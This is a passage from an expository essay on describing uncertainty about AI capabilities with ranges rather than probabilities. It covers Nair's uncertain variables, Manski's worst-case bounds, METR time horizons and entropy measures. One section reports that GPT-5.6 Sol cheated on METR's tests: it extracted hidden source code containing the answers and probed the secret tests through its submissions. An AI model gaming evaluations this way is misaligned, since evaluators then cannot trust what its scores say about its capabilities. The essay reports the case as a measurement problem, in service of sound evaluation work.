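# Measuring uncertainty about AI capabilities without probabilities

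## Ranges and probabilities as two descriptions of what is not known

A forecaster can describe an unknown quantity with a probability distribution or a range. A probability distribution lists the possible values and gives each one a weight. A range gives only the set of values the quantity could take, given what the forecaster knows. Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) use distributions. Control engineers, who design the systems that keep aircraft and chemical plants steady, often use ranges. There is a small body of mathematics, from information theory, control engineering and the theory of evidence, for measuring how large a range is and how much an observation shrinks it. Few people have applied it to AI, and only recently.

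Take the question of how long a task the best AI models will be able to complete by the end of 2027. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure of this, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Suppose somebody asks for the highest 50% time horizon that METR will have published by that date. One forecaster answers "between 16 and 1,024 hours", a span of six doublings. Another takes the same span and puts a probability on each doubling. (All these figures are inventions for the sake of the example.)

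| Time horizon, hours | 16–32 | 32–64 | 64–128 | 128–256 | 256–512 | 512–1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% |

A forecaster who gives probabilities can say that the horizon has a 20% chance of passing 256 hours, while one who gives a range can say only that it might. But the forecaster who gives probabilities also has to defend the 20% against someone who would put it at 10% or 40%, whereas a range has only two end points to defend.

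### Random variables and uncertain variables

The electrical engineer Girish Nair (2011), in *A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation*, gave the first kind of answer a formal footing. He starts where probability theory starts. An unknown quantity X is a function from a set Ω of underlying circumstances to a set of values. In the AI example, one element ω of Ω would be a complete course of events up to the end of 2027, and X(ω) the time horizon that results from it. Probability theory then adds a measure on Ω, which gives each collection of circumstances a share of a total of one, and this makes X a random variable. Nair leaves the measure out. He calls what remains an uncertain variable, and its range is simply

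$$[\![X]\!] = \{X(\omega) : \omega \in \Omega\}.$$

"Nonstochastic", in his title, means that no probability distribution enters at any step.

Nair wanted a framework without probabilities because designers of safety-critical plants need a guarantee for every run, against disturbances that may follow no known distribution. Telephone network designers, by contrast, can settle for good average performance, and electronic noise obeys physical laws that yield well-defined distributions. Nair grants that his framework does not suit every application.

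With probabilities in hand, a forecaster can also put a number on how much remains unknown. The standard measure is Shannon entropy, after the mathematician Claude Shannon, who introduced it in 1948. If the possible values have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

in bits. It equals zero when one value has probability one, and it reaches its maximum when all the values are equally probable. The table above gives 2.30 bits. Six equal probabilities would give $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. A bare range has no $p_i$ to put into the formula, so its counterpart, Hartley entropy, uses only the logarithm of the number of possible values. For six possible bands that is again 2.58 bits.

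### Why a range is not a uniform distribution

Although the figures match, we change the meaning if we read "somewhere between a and b" as "equally probable everywhere between a and b" so that we can use ordinary probability. Nair illustrates this with a receiver that picks up a signal Y = X + N, where the message X and the noise N each lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose first that X and N are independent random variables, each uniform on [−0.5, 0.5]. Their sum has a triangular distribution on [−1, 1], with density 1 − |y|. A sum near 0 can occur in many ways, because every value of X has a value of N that cancels it, while a sum near 1 requires both to be near their maximum. Three quarters of the probability therefore falls between −0.5 and 0.5, the middle half of the sum's range.

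Now suppose that X and N are uncertain variables. Nair calls them unrelated, the counterpart of independent, if every possible value of X can occur together with every possible value of N. If X and N are unrelated, we can conclude only that the range of Y is [−1, 1]. The hump in the middle disappears because it came from the uniform weights and the assumption of independence, which this description doesn't use.

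The difference between the two descriptions grows quickly when a forecaster adds up several unknowns. Ten errors, each between −0.5 and 0.5, have a sum in the range [−5, 5]. If the errors are also assumed to be independent and uniformly distributed, the sum has about a 95% probability of being within 1.8 of zero. The range omits useful information if the errors really are independent, but the narrower distribution is badly overconfident if they share a cause and all run high together.

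The shortcut also gives different probabilities depending on the unit the forecaster picks. Spreading probability evenly over the hours from 16 to 1,024 gives an 11% chance of a horizon below 128 hours, while spreading it evenly over the six doublings in that range gives a 50% chance. The range contains the same horizons in both cases. A forecaster who calls the uniform distribution a neutral way to express ignorance still has to specify whether it is uniform over hours or over doublings.

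### Chance and lack of knowledge

Some uncertainty comes from chance in the process being forecast. An AI model that attempts the same task eight times under identical conditions may succeed five times and fail three. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and repeated trials show how often each outcome occurs. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about something that has, or will have, a definite answer, and more information can reduce or remove it. Uncertainty about the best time horizon at the end of 2027 is mostly epistemic. That horizon will have only one value, so nobody can count how often it exceeds 256 hours.

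In 1921, the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* (2017), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn takes Knight's risk to cover cases with known objective probabilities, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from statistics on similar cases, and uncertainty to cover the rest. Knight's example of uncertainty was business decisions, which he thought "far too unique, generally speaking, for any sort of statistical tabulation". He noticed that people still put fractions on their own judgments, and he reluctantly called these estimates a third type of probability judgment.

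Knight's view of the mathematics of that third type is unclear. Economists mostly take him to mean that numerical probabilities do not apply to it, but Spohn suspects that he may have expected even these estimates to obey the usual axioms of probability, because he had no other model. Spohn himself concludes that risk requires probabilities and uncertainty does not, which still allows forecasters to use them under uncertainty. Many forecasters assign probabilities to one-off events as degrees of belief, and lack of knowledge alone does not show that they are wrong. A range is for a forecaster who judges that such probabilities would have too little basis in the case at hand.

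### Descriptions between the two

A forecaster who finds a range too crude and a distribution too bold has other options. From the least to the most that each allows a forecaster to assert, with the 2027 question as illustration, they are:

- A bare range gives the possible values, 16 to 1,024 hours, and grades none of them.
- A possibility distribution grades each value from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), so that 100 hours can have grade 1 and 1,000 hours grade 0.2, and the grades need not sum to one.
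- A mass function divides a total weight of one among sets of values, for example 0.5 to "16–128 hours", 0.3 to "256–1,024 hours" and 0.2 to the whole range, without splitting the weight inside any set.
- A credal set is a collection of probability distributions that the forecaster treats as all admissible, such as every distribution that puts the chance of passing 256 hours between 10% and 40%.
- A single distribution fixes one number for every such claim, here 20%.

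The order applies to the languages more than to individual forecasts. For example, a credal set that contains every distribution on 16 to 1,024 hours commits the forecaster to no more than the range alone. Mathematically, the first four descriptions run from special to general. Spohn sets out the main steps: possibility measures are a special case of the belief functions that mass functions generate, and belief functions are a special case of the lower bounds that a set of distributions yields. A single distribution is a credal set with one member.

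Published estimates of AI capabilities sometimes combine a range with a verbal statement of likelihood. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks it must answer without a chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning). It puts the horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and "probably around 15-40 mins". The wider interval is a rough range, and the word "probably" indicates how likely the narrower one is without giving a number. A confident estimate was harder because Astra came close to solving the whole test suite.

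### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's own time horizon is a different quantity, with longer tasks and models that can reason and use tools. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled person anything from one second to 30 hours. They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had to rely on researchers' estimates. Each model then made about eight attempts at each task, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

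$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Setting the success rate to 0.8 in the same curve and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$ with natural logarithms, so the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, so a ratio of four to six would put its 80% horizon between about 18 and 28 minutes. A forecast that omits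 the success rate is therefore ambiguous by two doublings or more.

The 50% figure mixes chance with lack of knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome varies from one attempt to the next only for the tasks with mixed results. For the others, the 50% reflects not knowing which kind of task the model will face.

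A model's time horizon is specific to the kind of work measured, and it is not the length of time the model can work alone. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or contractor with little context could do, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The technology writer Ramez Naam emphasizes this variation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. From figures that Google and OpenAI released about their own internal work, he estimates that the length of task models complete 80% of the time is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was four hours. These figures measure different kinds of work, so one range should not cover both unless the forecaster does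 not know which kind the question is about.

The 95% interval that METR publishes with each horizon is a statistical product, not a ready-made range. Kwa and colleagues computed theirs with a bootstrap, in which a program redraws the data 10,000 times and refits the curve each time. Each redraw samples families of related tasks, then tasks within those families, then individual attempts. The spread of the results indicates how far the estimate might move with another sample of similar tasks. By that standard, the intervals have held up reasonably well. When METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite in January 2026, it reported that the new values generally lay within the old intervals (METR, 2026).

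The ends of a 95% interval are not limits on what is possible. METR's first time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not think the upper end reflected the model's actual capabilities, because the task suite had too few long tasks to set an upper bound with confidence. A range based on everything METR knew about the model might well have had a lower upper end.

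The interval can also be too narrow, because the bootstrap varies only some of what is unknown and treats the human time for each task as exact. On the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in those times and found that the intervals widened by a modest 14%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would have a much larger effect, moving every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The shape of the curve is also an assumption. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did not assume that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. His fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model's horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes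 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Such errors tend to affect all models together. Kwa and colleagues note that a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon at once, so they trust the trend more than any single value. In the terminology of uncertain variables, the horizons of two models are related, and a forecaster who varies each one independently over its own interval will include combinations that the evidence rules out.

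In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that values at the top of the scale, above 16 hours, were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR published its results the same day in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

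## When a range can be defended and a probability cannot

A forecaster who answers "between 16 and 1,024 hours" and declines to weight the six doublings inside that range owes the reader a reason. Weights would make the forecast more useful. The case for leaving them out has three premises:

1. To defend a probability, a forecaster needs observed frequencies, a model that has passed tests, or a good record on similar questions.
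2. Some questions about AI capabilities come with none of these.
3. The forecaster can still defend bounds on the answer.

The economist Charles Manski has long made a similar case about economic and medical research. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) separates two reasons why data leave a question open. Statistical imprecision shrinks as the sample grows, but an identification problem remains however large the sample gets, because the data are the wrong kind to settle the question. When there is an identification problem, data and believable assumptions often narrow the answer only to a range, and researchers who want a single figure have to assume more. Manski thinks they do this far too readily because the scientific community and the public reward strong, simple findings, and he calls the result "incredible certitude".

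*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) repeats Manski's 2003 Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. A probability distribution over 16 to 1,024 hours includes the range and adds a weight for each part of it, so by this rule it needs more support than the range alone.

### Whether a probability needs outside support

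Subjective Bayesians treat every probability as a degree of belief, and they reject the demand that it be backed by frequencies, a tested model or a track record. They give two arguments that anyone facing uncertainty should have such probabilities.

One argument uses two betting tickets. The first pays $1 if the best time horizon passes 256 hours by the end of 2027, and the second pays $1 if it does not. A forecaster who buys each ticket for 60 cents spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever happens. A forecaster who sells each for 40 cents collects 80 cents and has to pay out $1, which is also a certain loss of 20 cents. Now suppose a forecaster sets one price for each ticket and will either buy or sell at that price. The forecaster can rule out such losses only if the prices obey the rules of probability, which here means that they add up to $1.

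The other argument is that a decision-maker has to take a position on the probability, even if they refuse to state one. Suppose a company can spend $1 million now on safeguards that would prevent a $10 million loss if the horizon passes 256 hours. If the company goes by expected cost, it should spend the money when the probability of passing 256 hours is above 10% and keep it when the probability is below 10%. It has to do one or the other, so either way the company acts as if it knew which side of 10% the probability was on.

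*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) sets out a formal version with five axioms about preferences. Among other things, a person must be able to rank simple bets and must have transitive preferences, which means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. They must also be able to match every event with a "standard event" that seems exactly as likely, such as drawing a red ball from an urn where 23 of the 100 balls are red. Anyone who satisfies all five axioms has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and chooses whatever maximises expected utility.

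Neither argument rules out something weaker than a single probability. In the betting argument, the forecaster has to buy and sell at the same price. A forecaster who buys the first ticket only at 10 cents or less, and sells it only at 40 cents or more, also avoids a certain loss. Those two prices correspond to a credal set in which the chance of passing 256 hours runs from 10% to 40%. A forecaster with a bare range would pay nothing for the ticket and would not sell it for less than $1.

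A company that buys the safeguards shows only that its probability, if it has one, is at least 10%. To get from there to a single number, the Bayesian needs the axiom about exact matching. Sosa and colleagues compare this step to measuring a length with a procedure of limited accuracy. Someone who gives a range because the evidence does not support an exact match will reject the axiom.

Coherence does not determine which probability a forecaster should assign. A forecaster who gives an event 10% and one who gives it 90% can both satisfy every axiom, and neither can use the axioms to show that the other is wrong. Dominitz and Manski raise this problem in survey research. The statistician Donald Rubin suggested in 1977 that researchers put a subjective probability distribution over how people who don't answer a survey might differ from those who do. Dominitz and Manski reply that researchers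 commonly have little credible basis for choosing such a distribution.

The Bayesians are right that a person may hold a probability and act on it without basing it on frequencies. But when a forecaster asks other people to accept the number, for example in advice to a government, it is reasonable to demand support for it.

### Why indifference does not supply the numbers

As Sosa and colleagues recount, Pierre-Simon Laplace used uniform distributions to represent ignorance. This follows the principle of indifference, a rule that assigns equal probability to possibilities when you have no reason to favour one over another. If the rule worked, a range alone would be enough to give you a probability distribution.

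It fails because a range does not determine which intervals to treat as equally likely, as with hours and doublings earlier. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the time horizon doubles every 90 to 210 days, and wants the chance that the doubling time is under 150 days. The same growth can be expressed as doublings per year, or as the factor by which the horizon grows in a year. The table gives the chance when probability is spread evenly over each of these measures in turn, using a 365-day year.

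| Spread evenly over | Limits | Value at 150 days | Chance of "under 150 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in days | 90 to 210 | 150 | 50% |
| Base-2 logarithm of the doubling time | 6.49 to 7.71 | 7.23 | 60% |
| Doublings per year | 1.74 to 4.06 | 2.43 | 70% |
| Growth factor per year | 3.3 to 16.6 | 5.4 | 84% |

A doubling time of 150 days is halfway between 90 and 210 days. In doublings per year, the same range runs from 1.74 to 4.06, and 150 days corresponds to 2.43, so 70% of the range represents faster growth than that.

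Using the logarithm removes only part of the disagreement. It gives 60% whether one starts from days or from doublings per year, and statisticians often use it for this reason, but somebody who starts from yearly growth factors still gets 84%. A defender of indifference who prefers the logarithm has to explain why that person is wrong. The explanation would have to be about how AI progress works, so it would no longer be an argument from ignorance.

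The probability also depends on the limits of the range. If the slow end moves from 210 days to 270, the chance in the first row falls from 50% to 33%, although the forecaster has learned nothing about doubling times below 210 days. The statement that the doubling time may or may not be under 150 days doesn't change with the unit or the limit, but it is much less informative.

### Which questions about AI lack support

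*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, reviews methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI primarily as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models did the primary drafting and the researchers directed, checked and revised it, so any figure taken from the review is best checked against the original study.

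Forecasts of AGI lack all three kinds of support. There are no frequencies, because AGI would arrive only once and has not arrived. The best-known models estimate when AI developers will have as much computing power as some anchor, typically the human brain. Estimates of the brain's capacity span orders of magnitude, and nobody has systematically replicated the models or looked for ways they fail. Some forecasters have good records on short-term questions, but their calibration may not carry over to AGI. In one tournament, skilled forecasters and AI experts discussed AI risks for months and still disagreed substantially at the end. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, which could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

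Tests of current models do not supply the missing evidence, because the leading models soon score near the maximum, and their scores then no longer show how fast they are improving. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with around 90% for human experts.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecaster who combined these into the range "2047 to 2116" would be treating answers to two different questions as uncertainty about one. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

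The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers nearer dates. Over 100 experts guided the work, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It contains four scenarios for 2030, which its writers developed with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

- Progress stalls, and AI systems do some tasks that take people hours, but with substantial human support.
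- Progress slows, and the systems become useful assistants that still cannot robustly learn new skills.
- Progress continues, and they complete many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, and they match or surpass people in cognitive tasks.

The report treats all four as plausible, gives no probability for any of them, and finds little expert consensus on which is most likely. Together they form a range, though the report doesn't call them one. Bengio and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to gaps in the evidence. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a particular capability will appear. They do not know how much training data will be available after 2030, or whether energy and chip production can keep up. They also have very little evidence on how far AI will speed up AI research.

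Some people will give a number even on that last question. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants estimated the chance that, within the next few years, six years of AI progress would happen in two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record.

Many other questions about AI have enough evidence to support an estimate. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, along with the general shift of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates. They rate the continuation of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its computing power and data, as medium, and specific dates for AGI as low. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict. Still, there is a long run of data on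 the computing power used to train leading models, which has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The forecasting platform Metaculus also has a good calibration record on questions that have resolved.

A forecaster who wants to know whether METR will publish a higher time horizon in the next six months can work from a trend and consult people with relevant track records. Giving a range without probabilities would waste that information. The argument for leaving out probabilities applies to questions about the more distant future, events without precedent, or quantities that nobody can yet measure well.

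Even a good trend supports only some of the probabilities that people draw from it. The scatter of past models around the trend line shows how far the next model is likely to fall from it if the trend continues. The scatter gives almost no information about whether the trend will continue, because there have been so few breaks to count. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives Astra a range that starts at 8 minutes, already above the evaluators' median forecast of about 7 minutes by 2028, which used data up to April 2026.

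### Where bounds come from

The safest bounds follow from the definition of the quantity. A test score must lie between 0 and 100% however AI develops, so those limits need no defense. But they are wide, and many quantities have a logical limit on only one side. A time horizon, for example, cannot be negative but has no maximum. A forecast of the highest time horizon METR will have published by some date has a better floor than zero, which is the highest it has published so far. That floor does not apply to a forecast of the figure METR's chart will show on that date, because METR can revise its earlier estimates. When it changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

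Manski's worst-case bounds get more out of the same idea by combining logical limits with data. Suppose an evaluator wants a model's success rate but has usable results for only a share q of the attempts, with a success rate of μ among them. In the worst case the model failed all the missing attempts, and in the best case it passed them all. The overall success rate θ must therefore satisfy

$$q\mu \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; q\mu + (1 - q).$$

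The width of this range is 1 − q, the share of results that are missing. If 80 of 100 attempts gave clean results and 60 of those were successes, the overall success rate is between 60% and 80%. The evaluator can get a single figure, 75%, by assuming that the missing attempts resemble the others, which statisticians call "missing at random". But nothing in the 80 clean results supports that assumption.

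If a fifth of the results still go missing, more attempts of the same kind reduce only the sampling error at each end of the range. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) shows how to account for this error with a method from Manski and the economist Guido Imbens that moves each bound outwards. In the example, this gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 87% with 100 attempts and about 59% to 81% with 10,000. More attempts would never make the interval narrower than 60% to 80%.

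The bounds are wider still for questions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose half of a group of programmers use an AI tool and 70% of them finish a task, while 50% of the rest finish it without the tool. Nobody observes how the users would have done without it, or how the others would have done with it. If everyone had used it, the completion rate would have been between 35% and 85%. If nobody had, it would have been between 25% and 75%. The tool's effect is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points. Without any data the range would be −100 to +100, so the data halve its width but do not show whether the tool helps.

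*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds often include zero. It adds that the statistician William Cochran considered such bounds for survey data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Dominitz and Manski report that US election polls now commonly have response rates below 2%, which would make a worst-case range at least 98 points wide.

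Weak assumptions can narrow the range. Dominitz and Manski give the example of limiting how far people who did not answer a poll can differ from those who did. In the example with 100 attempts, an evaluator might assume that the success rate on the missing attempts is within 20 points of the 75% on the clean ones. The range then narrows from 60–80% to 71–79%. A critic who disagrees with the 20-point limit can substitute another figure and recalculate the range.

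Worst-case bounds need a limit on each missing value, so they work for scores but not for time horizons. METR warns on its time-horizon tracker that some models go unmeasured for a while after release and others are never measured. Their horizons could in principle be anything above zero. The highest published figure therefore gives a lower bound on the best model's horizon, subject to measurement error, but no upper bound.

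A forecaster can also run every model that fits the evidence and take the lowest and highest results as a range. METR in effect produced two such results when it changed its task suite. Time horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. A range of 131 to 165 days leaves open whether the doubling time is under 150 days. However, the range contains the truth only if at least one of the models is about right, and METR's two suites share a method, many tasks and an organisation, so both results could be wrong in the same way.

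Some scientists would choose the simplest model. Manski finds no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he sees no reason not to report the predictions of all the plausible ones.

The last common source is the extremes of expert opinion. These depend heavily on who is asked, and adding people to the survey can only widen the range, so a single eccentric can set an end point. Leaving out the extremes makes the range more stable, but it then no longer covers every expert's opinion. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. The interval from 30% to 81% describes the spread of opinion in the middle of the group, and the truth may lie outside it. Experts also talk to each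 other and share incentives, so they can all be wrong in the same direction.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were.

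METR had to decide how to score those attempts, and the result depended on the decision:

| How METR scored detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far beyond the suite's reliable range |

These closely resemble Manski's bounds. When a model cheats, the evaluator doesn't see what it would have done within the rules. Counting every such attempt as a failure gives the low end, and counting every one as a success gives the high end. Discarding them amounts to assuming that Sol would have done about as well on those attempts as on comparable ones where METR detected no cheating. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the top of the resulting interval is nearly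 900 times the bottom.

Giving each scoring rule a probability of one third and reporting the average, about 117 hours, would be a mistake. The evaluator chooses the rule rather than drawing it at random, and more attempts would not reveal which rule is correct. The three rules also address different questions, and their average answers none of them. A company that wants to know how much legitimate work Sol can do will not want to count stolen answers, while someone worried about what the model can achieve by any means might.

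How many of the tasks Sol would have completed if it could not have cheated is still a factual question. Someone could assign probabilities to the possible answers, and new runs in a repaired test environment would provide frequencies. Until METR has those frequencies, it can defend the two extremes more easily than any weighting between them.

The ends of the range need care too, because every figure in the table has sampling error as well as uncertainty about scoring. METR's bootstrap estimates the sampling error within one scoring rule, but it does not cover differences between rules. A cautious range therefore uses the outer ends of the intervals, which puts its lower end at about 5 hours and leaves it with no defensible upper end. Even the 5-hour figure depends on METR having detected nearly all the cheating, since any undetected attempt may have counted as a success. METR adds that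 the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This conclusion is an upper bound stated in words, and it rests entirely on evidence from outside the time horizon test. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

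### The trouble with calling something impossible

A forecaster who gives a range of 16 to 1,024 hours claims that a horizon of 1,025 hours is impossible. This is a stronger claim than an ordinary probability forecast makes, because a forecast that leaves a 2% chance above 1,024 hours still allows for a horizon of 2,000 hours, which would prove the range wrong. Past frequencies cannot show that an outcome is impossible, since an event that has never happened may still happen. Ruling an outcome out is a stronger assumption than calling it unlikely, so by Manski's own Law of Decreasing Credibility, a tight range can be less credible than a spread-out distribution.

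This objection seems correct for many of the ranges people would want to use. It applies to ranges from models and experts, which are usually the informative ones, but not to the claim that a score lies between 0 and 100%, or to a worst-case bound on missing results. The exact end points are also hard to justify. Somebody who cannot choose between 20% and 25% for a probability will probably have no better reason for choosing 1,024 hours over 1,100 as an end point.

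The problem gets worse when the forecaster has not thought of all the possible outcomes, because an envelope of models leaves out any hypothesis the forecaster has not conceived. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, whom Manski quotes, warned that two conflicting hypotheses can both account for the known facts while there are probably many others that our minds are "unfitted to conceive".

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the central difficulty in analysing catastrophic harms from advanced AI is that analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong. Regulators assessing a new drug may not know how likely it is to damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and can count cases. Carpenter and colleagues therefore place the AI problem beyond Knight's uncertainty, which they take to mean known events with unknown probabilities. They divide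 catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the exercise would add scenarios to the list. The United States already does something similar for terrorism. Its insurers have to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete but still want probabilities at the end, which is almost the opposite of giving only a range.

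Their subject is harm, but capability forecasts can also leave out possible outcomes. Even a range covering every number of hours from zero upwards would not have included the outcome for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because METR could not obtain a robust figure. The problem is greater when forecasting which new abilities will appear, because the possible abilities don't lie on a numerical scale. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step.

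Evidence theory, the source of the mass functions described earlier, can represent outcomes missing from a forecaster's list. Probability theory requires a complete list of possibilities, and forecasters usually complete it with a catch-all such as "something else". *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (Fioretti, 2025) drops the catch-all and extends a model by the computer scientist Philippe Smets, in which some of the total weight can go to the empty set, which contains none of the listed possibilities. This weight, m(∅), represents outcomes that nobody has listed, while weight on the whole list, m(Θ), represents suspended judgement about the listed outcomes.

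The weight on the empty set comes from conflict in the evidence. Suppose one source puts 0.6 on "16–128 hours" and 0.4 on the whole list, while another puts 0.5 on "256–1,024 hours" and 0.5 on the whole list. The two ranges do not overlap, so Smets's rule multiplies their weights and assigns the product, 0.3, to the empty set. Fioretti reads this as a sign that the current understanding is failing and that something new may turn up, much as Sherlock Holmes looks for another explanation when clues do not fit.

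That reading is debatable. Two sources can also conflict because one is wrong, and then the truth may well be on the list. The reverse error seems more dangerous for AI forecasts. If all the sources have the same blind spot, they will agree, and the empty set will get no weight. The 0.6 and the 0.5 also need a defence, just as probabilities do. Fioretti's example with language models is about telling their creative answers from their false ones and involves no capability forecast.

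### Stating the assumptions behind a range

The best reply to these objections is to make the range conditional instead of claiming that values outside it are impossible. A forecaster can say that the horizon will be within certain limits if METR still publishes a 50% figure at the end of 2027, still counts cheating as failure, and finds that the doubling time has stayed between 90 and 210 days. The forecaster can also assume that nothing unlisted intervenes. A horizon of 2,000 hours would then show that at least one assumption had failed, and readers could check which. Dominitz and Manski make the same concession for decision theory as a whole. The decision maker has to specify the possible states of the world in advance, so the theory covers "known unknowns" but not unknown unknowns.

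Conditions are not a special advantage of ranges. A careful probability forecast depends on assumptions as well and should state them.

The reply also has a drawback, because someone who has to act on the forecast will ask how likely the assumptions are to hold, and a forecaster without probabilities cannot say. The forecaster can instead give several ranges, each with its assumptions, as in the example with 100 attempts, where stronger assumptions narrowed the success rate from 60–80% to 71–79% and then to 75%. Readers can then use the range with the strongest assumptions they accept. For some questions about AI, that range will be too wide to be of much use.

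## Measuring the size of a range

A forecaster who gives one range under weak assumptions and a narrower one under strong assumptions will want to say how much narrower the second is. Forecasters can measure the size of a range in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two ranges counts as larger.

The example here is METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. "Over 270" has no upper end, so the calculations mostly use the interval from 11.3 to 270 hours. The cap at 270 is only for the arithmetic, and METR's evidence does not support it. The sizes in bits are also illustrations and do not come from METR.

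### Counting possibilities

Hartley entropy, the logarithm of the number of possible values, goes back to the engineer Ralph Hartley, who proposed it in 1928 in work on telecommunications. In the notation of uncertain variables, it is

$$H_0[X] = \log_2 \big|[\![X]\!]\big| ,$$

where the bars stand for the number of values in the range. If METR's three results were the only possible values of Sol's horizon, its Hartley entropy would be $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The distance between the values makes no difference. A horizon of 11, 12 or 13 hours would also have 1.58 bits.

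The logarithm follows from three requirements. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi showed that only one function f of the number of possibilities meets all of them:

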